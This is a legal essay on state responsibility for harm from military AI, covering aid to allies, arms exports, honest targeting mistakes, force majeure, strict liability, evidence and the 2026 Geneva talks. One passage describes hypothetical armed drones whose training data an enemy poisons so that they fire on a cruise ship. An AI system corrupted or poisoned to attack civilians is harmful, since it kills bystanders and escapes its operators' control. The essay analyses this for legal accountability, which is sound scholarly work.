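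It can be hard to show that the supplier knew its ally was acting unlawfully. When the first unlawful strike happens, the supplier may honestly believe that its ally checks every name. After several similar mistakes, the supplier's officers will probably have realized that it doesn't. Boutin thinks the supplier becomes responsible once it is aware of the wrongful conduct, for instance through recurrent targeting errors, so any list it provides after that counts as knowing assistance.

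The International Law Commission's commentary is stricter, requiring the helping state to give its aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. The supplier could reply that it wanted its ally to hit soldiers and regretted the civilian deaths, and on a strict reading it might escape responsibility however many lists it sent. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement of intent belongs in Article 16, whose text mentions only knowledge. One way to reconcile the two is to infer intent when a state keeps helping although it is practically certain what will follow. A supplier that knows nobody checks the list would then meet the requirement, but one that only suspects this might not.

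Boutin mentions only knowledge, and accepts that Article 16 requires actual knowledge. This requirement gives the supplier a reason not to ask what happened to the people on its list. Common Article 1 would remove that reason, because it also makes a state responsible for what it should have known about.

In Boutin's other coalition example, one state repeatedly uses a biased system and its partners let it continue. The partners' responsibility would also have to rest mostly on Common Article 1, because partners who merely look on have not clearly aided that state, so Article 16 may not apply to them.

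But states and scholars dispute whether Common Article 1 concerns the conduct of other states. Bo and colleagues describe general agreement that a state must ensure respect by its own forces and others under its authority, but continuing disagreement about anyone else. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours the broader reading, as do Coco and Dias, who include foreign forces over which a state has reasonable influence. Bo and colleagues also note a dispute over whether the duty covers only the Geneva Conventions or all of humanitarian law. The answer matters for AI because the main rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol and in custom. The Protocol contains its own duty to ensure respect, but that duty binds only the Protocol's parties.

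### Exports and companies

A state that takes no part in a war can still be responsible under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility if it sells a weapon, a targeting program or a surveillance tool knowing that the buyer will use it to violate international law. Boutin argues that the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 adds more specific duties for its parties. Under Article 6 of the treaty, a state must not authorize a transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the items to commit war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the items could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian law or human rights.

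Article 7 is the more useful of the two for AI, because an exporter has to look into the risk even if it knows of no planned crime. But the treaty may not cover software. It applies to certain conventional weapons and their parts and components, and Boutin says only that AI usable in weapons systems "arguably" qualifies. A program that runs inside a missile is more plausibly a component than one that ranks suspects on an office computer, though the second may contribute to more deaths.

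Software also differs from a rifle because the seller often keeps updating it. An exporter who had no reason for suspicion at the time of sale may later learn how the buyer uses the system. If a state agency then supplies another update, it is providing new assistance, and the state's responsibility under Article 16 would depend on what it knows by then.

Most military AI comes from private companies, whose conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Boutin therefore relies on two further duties. A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, a principle from the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case. It must also take reasonable steps to protect human rights against private parties, which for AI means passing legislation where existing rules are inadequate. She wants clear legal standards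 for design and development, backed by testing and certification. They should cover more than arms manufacturers, since civilian products are also used in war. Her example is the commercial face-recognition system Clearview, which Ukraine began using in 2022.

Boutin expects states to shift responsibility onto one another when a company operates in several countries. She replies that each state must use reasonable diligence in regulating the companies within its jurisdiction, even if they also operate elsewhere. This addresses jurisdiction over the company but not over the victim. Coco and Dias describe the human rights duty as protecting people within the state's jurisdiction, and a family bombed abroad with the company's software may fall outside it. They think human rights obligations arguably extend to people abroad if the state has functional control over their enjoyment of their rights,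 but it would be a stretch to say that regulating a software company gives a state such control over everyone its products might harm.

The *Corfu Channel* principle could help in some of these cases, because it protects other states and does not depend on where the victims live. Coco and Dias give the example of a state that lets companies on its territory use face recognition on ethnic groups in another country, although the software was never trained to recognize them. In their view, the state should have known that this could violate the rights of the other country and its people. But they hold that a state breaches the principle only once an act contrary to another state's rights occurs. A government that leaves its AI companies unregulated may therefore face no claim under the principle until one of their products has done harm.

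## Does state responsibility close the accountability gap in practice?

If the relatives of the family killed in the house want the state to answer for the strike, they need evidence that the strike is attributable to the state and that it broke international law. They also need someone with the power to enforce their claim. Boutin's analysis of the battlefield deals with attribution, which is the easiest of these requirements to meet for an army's own strikes. She says in a footnote that she doesn't examine in detail the rules an attack may violate, so her conclusion that there is no responsibility gap assumes that the conduct was wrongful. Even if she is right, there could still be an accountability gap, in which nobody has to answer for the strike in practice.

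### Is an honest mistake a violation?

Lawyers disagree about whether an army violates the ban on attacking civilians when it kills a family by mistake because its software proposed the wrong house and an operator approved it.

Abhimanyu Jain, writing in a journal issue on autonomous weapons, argues from state practice that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. The issue's editors, Gaeta and Bo, disagree. In *Introduction*, they point out that the ban has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take part in the fighting, but none for mistakes, and that error is not among the circumstances that excuse a wrongful act under the ILC Articles. In her own article, Gaeta also says that reasonable mistakes make no difference to whether a state has violated many of the targeting rules.

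On Gaeta's view, the state is clearly in breach because its army attacked the house and the people inside were civilians who had taken no part in the fighting. The operator's beliefs and the software's test results don't matter. On Jain's view, the state can reply that any reasonable army would have made the same mistake. If that is true, there was no wrongful act, and the state owes the relatives nothing under these rules, even though everyone agrees that the missile belonged to the state.

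Pacholska finds a view like Jain's defensible and cites modest support for it. In 2005, a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia found no evidence that Eritrean shelling that destroyed civilian property was intended to target civilians or was otherwise unlawful. In 2017, the High Court in London described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret it as requiring intent. Some scholars disagree, arguing that the treaties mention wilfulness when they define the war crime, which suggests that the basic rule does not require it. Pacholska also rejects one argument for her own side, that states often compensate the victims of honest mistakes without admitting responsibility, because states do the same after obvious violations.

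Gaeta and Bo have the better argument from the text, but the relatives can't count on winning this point. A court might give weight to how major military powers read the rule, and the High Court's remark came in a case about arms exports, so neither side has much authority to rely on.

The uncertainty predates AI and also arose when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when Iran shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. In one version of Pacholska's military base example, human sentries look at approaching villagers and wrongly confirm that they are hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. She concludes that there was no violation if the commander had no other feasible way of checking, whether the error came from the software or the sentries. She accepts that this leaves a responsibility gap, but attributes it to humanitarian law rather than AI.

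The gap is narrower than it may seem, because an attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target. Pacholska writes that when attackers fail to take feasible precautions and hit civilians by mistake, lawyers commonly find that they violated both the duty to take precautions and the duty to distinguish. Her example is the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Jain's view therefore helps only an army that made every feasible check.

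AI makes it harder to say what those checks were. The operator had seconds to decide, too little time to find out that the address was old. The ministry could have found out, or could have given the operator ten minutes. If a court asks only what a reasonable operator would have done with a score and a few seconds, the state benefits from having told its operator so little. The state will probably lose if the court instead asks what a reasonable army would have done, including when it chose the software and set the time limit. Boutin's emphasis on decision-makers is more useful here than it was for attribution, because it focuses on the people who could have prevented the mistake.

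A state should also find it harder to excuse a repeated error as a reasonable mistake. Gaeta cites a warning that a flaw in one autonomous system is likely to exist in every identical system. An army that targets the wrong house and keeps using the same software without looking for the cause can hardly call the next such error reasonable.

### Force majeure

Even if the strike was a breach, the state may try to invoke force majeure. Article 23 of the ILC Articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, not just difficult.

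Pacholska writes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but she distinguishes it from a design failure. A missile that loses a fin in flight and falls on the house might qualify, but a program that gives too much weight to old addresses probably would not. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions for force majeure when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

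The main problem with a plea of force majeure is that the state could have held its fire. The state also knew that learning systems make errors, even if nobody could have predicted this particular error. Article 23 denies the excuse to a state that contributed to the situation or assumed the risk of it, and a state that fields a system it knows to be unpredictable has arguably done both. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for the loss.

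Pacholska asks whether it is a mistake of fact or a technical error when AI-powered reconnaissance gives a commander false information. Lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a breach of humanitarian law. She warns that treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error could be troublesome, and she is surely right, since a state could then avoid questions about its own care by attributing the harm to a malfunction.

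### When software starts the fighting

The same problem arises when a state decides to use force in the first place, and there a mistake could start a war. Legal scholarship on this subject offers three scenarios, all involving armed underwater drones that a state has sent out to defend itself:

- **A flawed system:** The drones mistake two foreign warships passing lawfully through the state's waters for an imminent attack, and sink them.
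- **A poisoned system:** An enemy has corrupted the drones' training data. They fire on a third country's cruise ship, which has 1,000 passengers, and on a naval centre on its territory.
- **Competing systems:** Two states' drones meet. One side's drones use sonar to inspect the other's, which respond by jamming it. The first side's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the other side's drones sink them.

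If the law allows no mistakes, the state with the flawed drones is responsible as soon as the warships sink. The few scholars who have considered the question more commonly hold that a state must act reasonably and in good faith. Responsibility then depends on how carefully the state trained and tested the drones, and it would be fair to make the state prove that it took enough care, because it has the test results.

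If an enemy poisons the data used by a state's drones, the state's responsibility depends largely on when this happened. If the enemy corrupted the data before the state tested the drones, reasonable tests should have revealed the problem. If the enemy broke in afterwards, the state might escape responsibility by showing that its security was reasonable, or might try to plead force majeure. The enemy may also be responsible if it could foresee that the drones would attack someone.

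The encounter between competing drones might have been excused as force majeure in 2015, when it would have been extraordinary. States now increasingly use these drones, so each side should have expected to meet another's and tested for it.

One proposal is to require extra checks before a state lets AI make or shape these decisions, such as trying to hack the system and testing it against rival systems. This would catch more careless states. But the two sides would still argue about whether the state had taken enough care, and if it had, the victims would still have no remedy.

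### Strict liability and "war torts"

Under strict liability, the state would have to pay however careful it had been. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a version of this in "War Torts" (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Her proposal would make states answer for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons without proof that anyone was at fault. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes the proposal as a response to the problem that a machine can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent.

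Boutin mentions a model from environmental law, in which someone who carries out a lawful but hazardous activity is liable for the damage even if they took care. This goes further than Crootof's proposal because it does not require a violation. Suppose the army had correctly identified a commander next door, and the family had died as incidental damage that was proportionate to the military advantage. Without a violation, the relatives would receive nothing under Crootof's proposal, but they could still be compensated under a rule for hazardous activities. In the original example, where the army attacked the wrong house, the relatives would not have to argue about whether the mistake was reasonable under either model, if states extended that model to software that only recommends targets.

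Boutin thinks states should debate strict liability, for instance at the annual meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but she does not endorse it. She says it would require new rules, and she is right, at least for harm that involves no violation. Pacholska likewise finds no general framework in international law for a state's responsibility for its objects, only special regimes such as the one for objects in space.

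States have not adopted strict liability for military AI, probably because it would expose them to far more claims than strict liability for satellites does. A satellite rarely falls on anyone, while an army at war may launch thousands of strikes. A rule covering only AI would also be odd, because it would compensate relatives of people killed by a program's map-reading error but not relatives of those killed because a pilot made the same error. It would give armies an incentive to deny that AI was involved. A rule covering all mistaken strikes would avoid these problems, but states would be even less likely to accept it.

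### Proving what happened

Gaeta calls military secrecy and opaque software two "black boxes" and notes that no precise international rules require states to disclose how they conduct their operations.

How much this hurts the relatives depends on how the court treats mistakes. On Gaeta's view, they have to show who fired the missile and who was in the house. Neighbours' testimony, death certificates, satellite images and pieces of the missile may be enough. If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, the court also needs to know what information the army had and what checks it made. The army has nearly all of that evidence.

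Secrecy is probably the bigger of the two obstacles. A court can see that the address was two years old, or that the operator approved the strike in four seconds, without understanding why the program gave the house a high score. Software can log such details automatically, and the log may be more reliable than a soldier's memory, but the relatives have difficulty getting hold of it.

International courts can help a little. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. But when Britain withheld naval orders as secret, the court did not hold that against Britain. The relatives' best argument may be that a state pleading a reasonable mistake should have to prove it. That seems fair, but international law has no uniform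 rule on who must prove what.

### Courts and compensation

The relatives cannot sue at the International Court of Justice themselves, because only states can bring cases there. Their government would have to be willing to bring the claim, and the state it sues must have consented to the court's jurisdiction. The Geneva Conventions do not provide that consent, so the government would have to find another treaty that does.

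Iran sued the United States in 1989 over the American navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner the year before. Attribution was never in serious doubt, because the navy had plainly fired the missiles. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on whether the attack was a breach. Under the settlement, the United States paid the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.

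Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol requires a party that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands", but national courts have mostly treated this as an obligation between states, which individuals cannot enforce. If the relatives sue in their own country, the courts will usually have to dismiss the case because foreign states have immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes committed in the Second World War. The relatives may be able to sue in the attacking state's courts, but they are likely to face national security arguments there.

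States can create a better forum if they want one. After their war, Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to set up a commission with what Pacholska calls an "exceedingly rare" mandate to decide on state responsibility for violations of humanitarian law.

### States, individuals and the public

These difficulties give some support to Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer who argued in 2017 that state responsibility was not a satisfactory way to deal with autonomous weapons. Pacholska lists him as favouring individual over collective responsibility. Individual responsibility is attractive because when a state pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and the official who approved a bad system may be promoted.

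Boutin replies that the two kinds of responsibility are complementary, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks she wants to replace trials with compensation. It is less reassuring when no one can be held criminally responsible because no one had the required state of mind. Only state responsibility is then left, and if the relatives also fail to get their claim heard, nobody answers for the strike. Amoroso's preference would not help them in that case either, because there would be nobody to convict.

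*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 paper mainly about cyber weapons, points out that a state's responsibility to other states does not require it to tell its own legislature or public anything. A state could keep a complete record of who authorized an attack and disclose none of it at home. The paper's examples include Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme that the paper attributes to the United States and Israel. No congressional committee was briefed before the operation, and the public learned about it years later from journalists.

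The paper proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon for certain offensive operations. Members could then hold a closed session to question the staff who had reviewed the decision, and publish a redacted summary. This would require no treaty or cooperation from another state. However, the paper compares oversight bodies in six democracies and finds that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also withhold information about particular ongoing operations.

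A similar rule for targeting software could have led someone to ask why operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Asking would not compensate the family's relatives, but the question might reach the ministry sooner than a lawsuit would. The authors say they know of no direct test of whether their system of questioning would work.

### What states decided in Geneva

New rules could deal with some of these problems, and in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to review it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot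 hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Any one of the 128 parties can do this because they decide by consensus.

The experts' working text for the talks has a heading on states' obligations to ensure human responsibility and accountability, according to Digital Watch. In their 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, the experts had already affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons. This is consistent with Boutin's position on attribution, but a court could not use it to decide whether a mistaken attack is wrongful.

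A more specific ban could help close the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a house is not, even if soldiers are using it. A state that sent an autonomous weapon against a house would then violate the treaty even if it had good reason to think fighters were inside, so the argument that it made an honest mistake would matter much less.

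The relatives in the example would probably still gain nothing from such a treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December, covers weapons that can engage a target without intervention, but an operator approved the strike on the house.
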